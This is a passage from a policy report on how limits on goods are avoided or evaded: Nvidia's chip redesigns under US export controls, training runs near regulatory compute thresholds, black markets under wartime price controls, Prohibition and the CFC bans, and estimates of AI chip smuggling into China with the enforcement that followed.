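Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gimps H100 Hopper GPU to sell as H800 to China* explained that training takes longer when chips exchange data more slowly, as they do with the H800's slower connection. But engineers can reduce the delay by arranging the work so that chips communicate less or calculate while they wait. The limit therefore made training less convenient but did not prevent it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, on which it built DeepSeek-R1.

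In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which runs the controls, responded by dropping the limit on connection speed. It restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, meaning performance relative to chip area. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* reported that this ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China.

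According to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*, the density limit was also meant to keep buyers from simply using a larger number of smaller chips. If a manufacturer cut a restricted design in half, each half would have half the performance and could pass the performance limit. But each would also have half the area, so its density would be unchanged and it would still fail the density limit. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the rule added a second tier covering less powerful chips that could still train large AI systems.

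The government gave buyers little warning of the 2022 rule because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a six-month delay would have given Chinese users time to buy chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. Some companies complained that the short notice made a complicated rule harder to follow, so the 2023 version gave them 30 days' notice of most provisions.

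Nvidia then designed three more chips, the H20, L20 and L2. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* found that they were right at the new limits on performance and density. The H20 has only about a seventh of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, so it is much worse for training. Yet SemiAnalysis calculated that it would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models.

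The H20 can be faster because the speed of running a model often depends less on arithmetic than on how quickly the chip reads the model's numbers from memory. The 2023 rule limited arithmetic performance but not memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 very fast memory. The US government also barred the H20 in 2025 but later allowed some sales.

Whether Nvidia's redesign counts as compliance or avoidance depends on the purpose of the rules. If the only aim was to keep the fastest chips out of China, the redesign was consistent with it. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted to stop China from training and using advanced AI models for military purposes, and the redesigned chips partly defeated that aim.

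A cap on compute could leave a similar gap if it counted only arithmetic speed. The draft treaty would leave 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, which could be over 100 H20s if measured by peak arithmetic speed. On SemiAnalysis's figures, those H20s could do the work of more than 120 H100s when running a language model. The limit would still restrict training but would do much less to restrict the use of existing models.

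### Training runs near 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

No published evidence shows that developers keep training runs just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP or California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The duties tied to these thresholds are recent, with the EU's applying since August 2025 and California's since January 2026.

A cluster of training runs just under the limit would be hard to detect even if it existed. Few developers train models of this size, and many do not disclose how much compute they used. If an outside estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a run estimated at 10^25 operations might have used from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. By contrast, the French and Japanese researchers had exact figures for thousands of firms and cars.

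The largest developers also have little reason to stay below these thresholds. Assuming that an H100 does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs about $170 million. A company willing to spend that much is unlikely to weaken its model to avoid publishing safety information. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million, so the EU's testing and reporting duties might matter more to a smaller company. Developers would have a much stronger reason to stay below a cap, because they could not lawfully exceed it by testing and reporting.

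Developers can have commercial reasons for a smaller training run, so one is not by itself evidence of avoidance. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind AI models, thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI could improve a smaller model quickly by putting more effort into the later stages of training, and did not want to wait for a larger one with competitors close behind. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the month before California's governor signed the state's Act.

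A change in the thresholds would provide a better test. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure. If it did, and the sizes of new training runs shifted with the threshold, as the weights of Japanese cars did in 2009, that would be good evidence that developers were designing their models around the rule.

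## Black markets under price controls and bans on goods

People who cannot legally avoid a limit can still break it. To judge how much this weakens the limit, one needs to know both the size of the illegal trade and total sales, legal and illegal. Suppose a ban cuts legal sales of a good from 100 tonnes a year to 10, and smugglers then sell 15. Illegal trade makes up 60% of the market, but total sales have still fallen by 75%.

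Researchers have tried to estimate both quantities for American price controls in the Second World War, alcohol Prohibition, and the phase-out of gases that damage the ozone layer.

### American price controls in the Second World War

In 1942 the Office of Price Administration (OPA) froze most American prices with a regulation called "General Max". According to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Holding the Line on Inflation*, the regulation had limited success, partly because it did not cover farm prices and wages. The OPA had to write or amend a regulation every time it let a seller charge more, and the rules became hard to follow. In April 1943 President Roosevelt's "hold-the-line" order froze most prices more firmly.

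Many sellers hid price increases. In Econlib, Rockoff describes how butchers added fat to hamburger and confectioners made smaller chocolate bars from worse ingredients. Clothing manufacturers dropped their cheaper lines, so customers had to buy expensive ones, and the government repeatedly tried and failed to stop them. Other manufacturers made small changes to an old product and sold it as a new one. Rockoff calls all this evasion, but some of it was lawful avoidance, since a smaller chocolate bar broke no rule unless the OPA had fixed its size.

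The trade in meat was more plainly illegal. According to Nebraska Studies' *The Black Market*, cattle buyers paid ranchers extra to sell animals straight from the fields, avoiding public auctions and their price ceilings. Packers slaughtered the cattle and offered the beef to shops with empty shelves at the ceiling price plus a secret cash payment.

Indiana University Pressbooks' *Black Markets during World War II* cites a Department of Agriculture estimate that 20% of all meat reached the black market. It also reports that 90% of wholesale and slaughterhouse transactions exceeded the legal ceilings. Neither figure measures how much extra buyers paid, since a sale at a cent a pound over the ceiling counts the same as one at double the legal price.

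Most of this trade went through legal businesses. The sociologist Marshall Clinard, who had worked in the OPA's enforcement department, subtitled his 1952 book on the black market *A Study of White Collar Crime*. An article for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, cites an estimate that the authorities charged one in fifteen businesses with illegal transactions and gave one in five some kind of warning. The OPA had between 2,000 and 5,000 investigators at different times but still missed many violations. The same article quotes Rockoff's warning that any estimate of black-market activity has a wide margin of error.

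Despite all this, the controls held prices down. EBSCO, a reference publisher, puts inflation at just over 2% during the Second World War, compared with more than 16% during the First. The 2% figure fits 1944 and 1945 but not 1942, when consumer prices rose by about 9%. Official figures also didn't account for part of the fall in the quality of goods, and the controls only postponed some of the inflation, since prices jumped by about 18% in 1946 as the controls ended. Even so, Rockoff concluded in his 1984 book *Drastic Measures*, which FEE quotes, that a modern state has the power to control prices.

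### What rationing added, and why Britain had less evasion

Because the price ceilings caused shortages, the government also rationed some goods and gave each household coupons for a fixed amount. Rockoff explains that this made cheating harder at every stage of supply, because producers needed coupons to match their output. Consumers also had less reason to pay a bribe because they could count on a minimum amount.

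But coupons tracked only goods that entered the system. A buyer could collect a steer from a remote ranch and slaughter it without recording it, and so needed no matching coupons. Local boards could grant extra rations to people with special needs, such as a long drive to work, which made favouritism possible.

*Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Mills and Rockoff, 1987) compares the two countries' wartime controls and concludes that Britain had less evasion. The comparison was difficult because neither country had a record of the prices people actually paid. Mills and Rockoff tried indirect evidence, including hours worked, raw materials used and the average denomination of money in circulation, but found none of it reliable enough.

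They also modelled each country's price level from 1915 to 1960, using the money supply, output and interest rates. When they added the number of enforcement cases relative to output, a higher ratio was associated with lower prices. They claimed only that this was consistent with enforcement having worked.

Mills and Rockoff considered several explanations for the difference and settled on what they called the degree of regimentation. Britain controlled every stage of production, whereas a control on only the final sale lets producers divert goods at earlier stages. Britain also limited the range of products at each stage. When only a few coat designs are permitted, an inspector can easily tell whether a manufacturer has used less cloth, but American officials had to judge thousands of different products. Britain also spent relatively more on managing and enforcing its controls.

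The price controls that President Nixon introduced in August 1971 lasted in various forms until April 1974, without general rationing or a war effort to encourage compliance. Rockoff notes that monetary policy stayed expansionary, and perhaps became more so, because the controls seemed to relieve the central bank of responsibility for inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 3% in 1972 and 12% in 1974. A sharp rise in world oil prices caused part of that increase, so the figures do not measure how badly the controls failed.

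Price controls on petrol made buyers spend time as well as money. Rockoff gives an example from 1979, when the controls were still in force. A driver buys ten gallons at a fixed price of $1.00 a gallon when the market price would have been $1.20. If she waits half an hour and values her time at $8 an hour, the petrol costs her $1.40 a gallon including her time, so the control has made her worse off even though nobody has broken the law.

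### Alcohol Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks, but did not ban drinking them. Legal sales almost disappeared, and so did the sales records that would have shown how much people drank.

*Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates the missing consumption figures from statistics on alcohol-related deaths, mental illness and crime, including deaths from cirrhosis of the liver and arrests for drunkenness. The method uses data from years when alcohol was legal to establish how each statistic moves with consumption. For example, if a 10% fall in drinking had usually gone with a 10% fall in arrests, a 50% fall in arrests during Prohibition would suggest that drinking had halved.

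"Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition" (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) found that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years as illegal suppliers became established. Almost all of that later drinking was illegal, so by the late 1920s there was an enormous black market, even though people drank about a third less than before Prohibition.

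How much of that reduction Prohibition caused is less clear. Drinking was virtually the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and took about a decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. If the ban had still been reducing consumption by a third in 1933, one might expect a jump when it ended. But the Depression had left people with less to spend, and those who had lost the habit of drinking, or never acquired it, would not have started at once.

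The indirect measures of drinking also have weaknesses. Deaths from cirrhosis can fall soon after people drink less, because the liver partly recovers, but heavier drinking may take years or decades to cause the disease. Cirrhosis figures could therefore show the initial drop in drinking but hide much of the later rebound. Arrests depend on policing as well as on how much people drink.

Later work by Miron found weaker effects. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it, possibly because illegal suppliers could escape taxes and regulations cheaply, so prices did not rise much. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared cirrhosis deaths between states and found that state bans had made little difference, while national Prohibition had reduced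 cirrhosis by about 10–20%. Estimates of the reduction therefore range from nothing to about a third for the later years.

Prohibition also bears on the fourth premise of the backfire argument, that hidden activity is more dangerous than what it replaces. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the ban pushed people from beer to spirits. Avoiding detection is the largest cost of selling an illegal product, and whiskey is easier to hide than beer with the same amount of alcohol. Beer prices rose by more than 700% and spirits prices by 270%, so beer more than doubled in price relative to spirits.

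The institute concludes that people drank more spirits in absolute terms than before Prohibition. Prices are good evidence of a shift towards spirits, but the estimate of total spirits consumption is weaker because bootleggers kept no public accounts. Some of what they sold was industrial alcohol that manufacturers had poisoned, as the law required.

Miron (1999), in *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol*, found that over much of the twentieth century, U.S. homicide rates rose when the government enforced its bans on drugs and alcohol more strictly. The result held after he controlled for the age of the population, the number of people in prison, economic conditions, access to guns and the death penalty. A causal link is plausible because people in an illegal trade cannot take disputes to court and may settle them with violence instead. But a correlation from one country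 cannot rule out every other cause, and the result combines the bans on alcohol and drugs.

Consumption can therefore fall while the harm per unit rises. If Prohibition cut drinking by a third, each remaining drink would have had to be over 50% more harmful for total harm to rise. Nobody has measured all the harms well enough to say whether that happened.

### CFC smuggling in the 1990s

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols and insulating foam, but these gases destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to stop making CFCs, and rich countries had to stop first. Researchers at the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, date the EU's general production ban to 1995 and the American one to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

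During those years, CFCs were banned in some countries but still legal in others. Millions of American cars had air conditioners that could not use the new refrigerants, so demand for CFCs continued after legal production ended. According to the Minnesota Daily, a pound of CFCs cost less than $2 in India or Mexico and $13 to $20 on the American black market. The United States also taxed CFCs heavily, and smugglers could keep the money that legal sellers paid in tax.

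The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* reported that black-market Freon came from countries including Russia, China, India and Britain. The trade first centred on Miami, where the Operation Cool Breeze task force seized more than a million pounds of it and won 17 convictions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market*. By early 1997, customs officials saw smugglers moving to the Mexican border. An official in Los Angeles told the newspaper about a taco stand in Tijuana that also sold one-pound cans of refrigerant, small enough to carry across the border in a pocket.

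Officials estimated that smugglers brought 20 million pounds of CFCs into the United States in 1996, and said they had confiscated 1.5 million pounds to date. Even if all the confiscated CFCs had arrived that year, officials would have caught only 7.5% of the year's smuggled supply. *Buying, selling black market CFCs* (2000), an article in the trade magazine ACHR News, reported that by July 2000 there had been 662 seizures, 87 convictions and two million pounds seized, a tenth of the estimated smuggling in 1996 alone.

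The Dehon Group, which had about a third of the European CFC business, estimated Europe's illegal trade from its own sales. It used them to estimate total sales, then subtracted the legal supply, which came from permitted production, stockpiles and recycling. Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* reported that the remainder was about 8,000 tonnes in 1995 and 6,500 tonnes in 1996. Any error in the estimate of total sales or legal supply would cause an equal error in the remainder.

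These quantities were large for smugglers but small compared with the old legal market. Twenty million pounds is about 9,000 tonnes, and Americans had used roughly 300,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in the mid-1980s. Officials stopped little of the smuggling, yet it replaced only about 3% of former use and shrank as old cars and refrigerators wore out. The Environmental Investigation Agency later found that CFC smuggling had waned but that illegal trade had grown in HCFCs, the less damaging gases that had replaced CFCs and were now being phased out themselves.

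### The illegal CFC-11 of the 2010s

After 2010 no country could legally produce CFCs for ordinary uses, so smugglers could no longer buy them from lawful factories abroad. Reported production of CFC-11, once widely used to make foam, was close to zero. Old foam would still leak the gas slowly, but as those leaks declined, its concentration in the atmosphere should have fallen faster.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that the fall in atmospheric concentrations of CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, to about 67,000 tonnes.

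Changes in the wind could have produced some of the apparent rise in CFC-11 emissions, so the researchers looked for other signs. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, as it would if emissions in the north had risen. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Simulations of the atmosphere suggested that natural changes could account for up to half of the estimated increase. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier, so the remaining explanation was unreported new production.

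In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and wind patterns to work out where the polluted air had come from. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that campaigners and journalists had already reported Chinese foam manufacturers using CFC-11, and that the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants.

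In *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) estimated that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had increased by 7,000 tonnes a year, which would explain 60% of the global rise, plus or minus 40 percentage points. The source of the rest is unclear because few parts of the world have monitoring stations close enough to trace emissions to a region.

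Emissions fell quickly after the discovery became public. In 2019 they were 18,000 tonnes lower than in 2018 and back to the level of 2008–2012. China's increased inspections probably helped, although inspectors had found only small amounts of illegal production compared with what atmospheric measurements indicated. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a continued fall in emissions of CFC-12, a related gas, as evidence that the phase-out in China has succeeded.

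The extra 13,000 tonnes a year was about 4% of the late-1980s peak of 350,000 tonnes. Total emissions, including the illegal gas, were still 81% below that peak. However, emissions understate illegal production, because most of the gas in new foam stays there for years. Later estimates of unreported production average between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year for 2013 to 2018. The top of that range is over a quarter of peak emissions, so the breach may have been much larger than the first measurements suggested.

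The illegal gas still did limited damage. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that it would delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally. Lawful emissions could delay it much longer. The protocol exempts gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, on the assumption that little escapes. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* describes 2026 research in which the expected leakage was 3.6% of production instead of 0.5%. Without further measures, leakage at that rate could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

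### What made the difference, and how AI chips compare

CFCs were easier to suppress than meat or alcohol, but border inspections contributed little to this because they missed most of the smuggling.

| | Wartime meat | Alcohol | CFCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Huge numbers of farms and slaughterhouses | Anyone with sugar, yeast and a still | Chemical plants, later including illegal ones | Very few firms |
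| Legal substitutes | Other food | None for people who wanted alcohol | New refrigerants and foaming gases | Slower chips and more efficient algorithms |
| Public support | Strong in wartime, but weaker over time | Divided, then too weak to prevent repeal | Little organised opposition from consumers | Untested |
| Trace of illegal use | Little beyond business records | Deaths and arrests | Gas measurable worldwide | No worldwide measure |

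AI chips most resemble CFCs, because few companies make either. A government can monitor a handful of chip factories far more easily than thousands of cattle ranches, and nobody can make an advanced chip at home. But a cap in one country would leave factories elsewhere free to supply smugglers, as happened with CFCs in the 1990s.

Chips are also easier to smuggle than CFCs. An H100 costs roughly $31,000, according to Scher and colleagues' figures. A smuggler would have to carry over 1,500 pounds of CFCs, at $20 a pound, to match that value. Illegal trade favours compact goods, as it did during Prohibition, and a chip holds far more value for its size than whiskey.

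Using the chips in secret is harder. A single smuggled bottle of liquor or can of refrigerant is useful to its buyer, so a black market in either can consist of many small sales to strangers. Frontier AI research needs many chips working together, so a thousand chips spread among a thousand buyers would contribute little to it, although they could still run existing models.

Research compute also has no equivalent of the millions of drinkers who wanted Prohibition to fail. But established companies may still evade a cap, as they did in the American meat trade. That black market ran largely through lawful businesses, which already had customers, suppliers and equipment. An AI company that hid research on its own declared chips would have the same advantages and would not need smuggled chips.

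Substitutes would help less with AI than they did with CFCs. A new refrigerant cooled a car without damaging the ozone layer, so switching to it served the purpose of the ban. If compute is capped because highly capable models are dangerous, a more efficient algorithm that produces an equally capable model creates the same danger.

Illegal chips would also keep working for years after the smuggling stopped. Households use up black-market beef quickly, so cutting off the supply soon ends the consumption. CFC-11 in foam is more like chips, since it keeps leaking long after the illegal factory has closed.

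The Montreal Protocol could rely on atmospheric measurements of total global emissions, which no company or government could falsify, but an AI cap would have no equivalent. Even with these measurements, a rise in emissions that began in 2013 was not published until 2018. The ozone layer recovers over decades and could tolerate that delay, but AI changes much faster. If the computing operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a hidden project would need only 1/243 as many after five years.

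## Smuggling of AI chips under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still taken large numbers of them there. This smuggling is the best direct evidence of how people evade a limit on AI hardware, because it is documented in court cases, interviews with sellers and several statistical estimates. The estimates cover chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rented abroad.

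### The controls since October 2022

The first broad controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. Their stated purpose was to hinder China's military modernisation, intelligence gathering and surveillance (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened them in October 2023, after Nvidia designed chips to fit the original limits, and revised them again in December 2024.

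In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country. The chip industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

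Policy on weaker chips changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department halted sales of Nvidia's H20 by requiring a licence. The department relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. The department later approved large sales to Chinese buyers, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules on countries that smugglers use as transit points. Because the rules kept changing, it is hard to attribute a yearly rise or fall in smuggling to any one of them.

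### Prosecutions and allegations

The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The indictment alleges that servers worth $2.5 billion went to a company in Southeast Asia and that most of them continued to China. It values only the servers that reached China in April and May 2025, at about $510 million.

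The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. According to the indictment, he helped deceive a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers that were already in China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed but does not prove the full $2.5 billion or the guilt of the other two.

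The allegations against Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, are less well established. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's own checks of its sites had found about 86,000. Nobody has publicly shown where the other roughly 50,000 went. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

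Some smaller smuggling attempts failed. Prosecutors in Florida said one group had shipped 400 older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement had stopped two more shipments. In another case described by Gerut, three people allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, most of them with restricted chips, and later ordered another 500. Both orders fell through, the first because of a seller's compliance checks. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a Californian company owner in a separate case. By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration.

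In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over 74 servers containing Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest at the time of the alleged shipments. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that the servers were worth nearly $40 million and that the group allegedly moved them by ordinary sea, air and road freight. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and argued that complete systems, which can weigh nearly two tonnes, were too large to smuggle. If the charges are accurate, the weight of the equipment was not a major obstacle.

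### How Epoch AI estimated the total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much AI compute was smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China and 3% of the world's. The estimate comes from two models of the total amount smuggled, one based on chips that left lawful supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China.

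The diversion model starts from a dozen alleged cases, which together involve about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for roughly 90% of that total. The model then lowers the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, and raises it to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

A simplified version of the calculation uses the midpoint of each range. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The midpoints are about 106,000 and 55,000 H100-equivalents, and the smaller cases add 28,000, for a total of about 190,000. Subtracting a fifth to allow for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000. If authorities and journalists had discovered 25% of the smuggled chips, the true total would be about 600,000. The full model repeated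 the calculation many times with random values from each range and gave a median of 530,000.

The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock restricted chips. Many sold a few dozen chips a month, but one seller described a single order of 2,000. If 75 sellers averaged 2,000 chips a year, they would sell 150,000. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such sellers, so the total number smuggled in this example would be about 183,000 a year.

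This model produced a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its weakest input is sales per seller, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

The two medians are fairly close, which gives the estimates some support, but the models are not independent because they share some cases and much of the same journalism. Epoch AI combined them by averaging their simulated results and acknowledges that this narrowed the final range. The real uncertainty may therefore be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

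### What nobody knows about detection

The detection rate, meaning the share of smuggling that investigators already know about, matters more to the diversion model than any other input. Epoch AI considered rates from 10% to 80%, although a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. With the 150,000 H100-equivalents from the simplified calculation, a rate of 10% implies a true total of 1.5 million, eight times the total of about 190,000 implied by a rate of 80%.

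The researchers based their central figure of 25% on studies of other offences, which estimated detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. They thought these were better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct earlier deals from financial records.

Detection here includes cases discovered only after the goods arrived. Most of the chips in the Supermicro case had allegedly reached China before the indictment, whereas the smuggled CFCs that officials seized never reached a buyer.

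The result also depends on whether the allegations are accurate. The simplified calculation gives about 600,000, but this would fall to about 430,000 if every missing Megaspeed chip turned out to be in a lawful location, or rise to nearly 800,000 if all of them were shown to have gone to China.

### The estimates compared

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Its range of possible values ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025.

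| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | Uses the CNAS figure | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | No estimate | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates agree more closely on the number of chips than on their computing power. Epoch AI assumed that smugglers moved more of the newest models. In 2025 it expected about half the smuggled chips to be Blackwells, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100, whereas ChinaTalk expected more H100s.

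The three estimates are not independent, which weakens the support their agreement provides. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical Chinese seller handled, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

As a cruder check that did not use the model, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 advertisements for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers may exaggerate their stock and two of them may advertise the same chips. Still, the data suggest that the trade involved far more than the few thousand chips in the smaller court cases.

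### The H20 ban of 2025

The halt in H20 sales gives some idea of what happens when a government tightens a limit. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was barred. One seller alone reportedly handled almost $400 million. Epoch AI estimated the whole trade at roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents.

Before the ban, Chinese companies legally imported H20s worth almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Those sales began in 2024, so they averaged at least $3.5 billion and 40,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. Measured by arithmetic speed, the smuggled chips could have replaced at most about three months' worth of lost imports at that average rate. They would have replaced less of the lost capacity for running trained models, because the H20 is unusually good at that task.

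It is less certain that the ban caused this trade. Nobody has a reliable figure for smuggling in the months before the ban, and some of the later trade would have happened anyway. The most popular smuggled chip, the Blackwell B200, was never legal to sell to China and was becoming widely available elsewhere at about the time of the ban. Smugglers might have sought it even if the H20, a weaker chip, had stayed on sale.

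Black-market demand seems to have fallen when the United States lifted its ban on H20s in July, as one would expect if buyers had been replacing H20s with smuggled chips. It is unclear whether that demand recovered after China restricted H20 imports. The episode is reasonable evidence that removing a legal substitute increases smuggling, but it does not show by how much.

### Large leakage and a lasting shortage

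CNAS concluded that smuggling had probably undermined the controls significantly, and the later figures support this. Epoch AI's work implies that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so 660,000 smuggled ones would have increased its compute by about half. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied more than all legal sources combined.

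The same figures imply that China had less than a tenth of the world's compute even with the smuggled chips. Together, the smuggled chips would roughly match what xAI, a single American developer, had at the time, but they were spread among many buyers. The resale model counts the chips that sellers handled, not the chips that each customer owned, so it does not show how many ended up in clusters large enough to train a frontier model.

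Smuggled chips typically sold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, another sign of shortage. One broker reportedly sold chips with a list value of about $50 million for $103 million, and another charged $230 million for chips worth $180 million. A Chinese company paying double got half as many chips for its money and no repairs or support from Nvidia, which says it refuses to provide them for diverted systems.

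Such a premium shows that buyers could not get all they wanted at the ordinary price. It also covers the smugglers' costs and risks, so it does not measure scarcity alone. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is some evidence against a general shortage. One possible explanation is that China had plenty of older chips in small clusters but too few of the newest ones, though rental prices alone cannot establish this.

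Smuggling undid a substantial part of the limit, but Chinese developers still had fewer chips and paid more for them. Nobody knows how many they would have bought without the controls, so nobody can say what percentage of the intended reduction was achieved.

### Enforcement by December 2026

For most of this period the United States spent little on enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security spent $55 million a year enforcing all export controls, while CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals. Congress has since given the bureau another $44 million, and the administration has requested $450 million for the whole bureau in fiscal 2027, with enough posts to double its workforce.

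Penalties have grown too. In February 2026 the bureau fined Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, $252 million, twice the value of its illegal shipments. A chip smuggler who resells at 1.5 to 2 times the purchase price gains 50 to 100% of that price, before costs. At a detection rate of 25%, Becker's rule implies that a fine would have to be two to four times the purchase price to deter a smuggler who kept the profit. A fine in the same proportion as Applied Materials' would be at the bottom of that range. Smugglers' costs and the risk of prison would lower the fine needed to deter them.

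Enforcement has also been slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia says it had put the company on an internal block list by the summer of 2025. The Business Times reported, based on shipping records, that over $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed in about eight months after that. The department did not formally restrict Megaspeed until it added the company to the Entity List in November 2026.

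Commentators disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that it would have almost no effect because it omitted a provision on foreign-made products, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* countered that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. Because of the listing, officials will also normally refuse Megaspeed licences that they might otherwise have granted.

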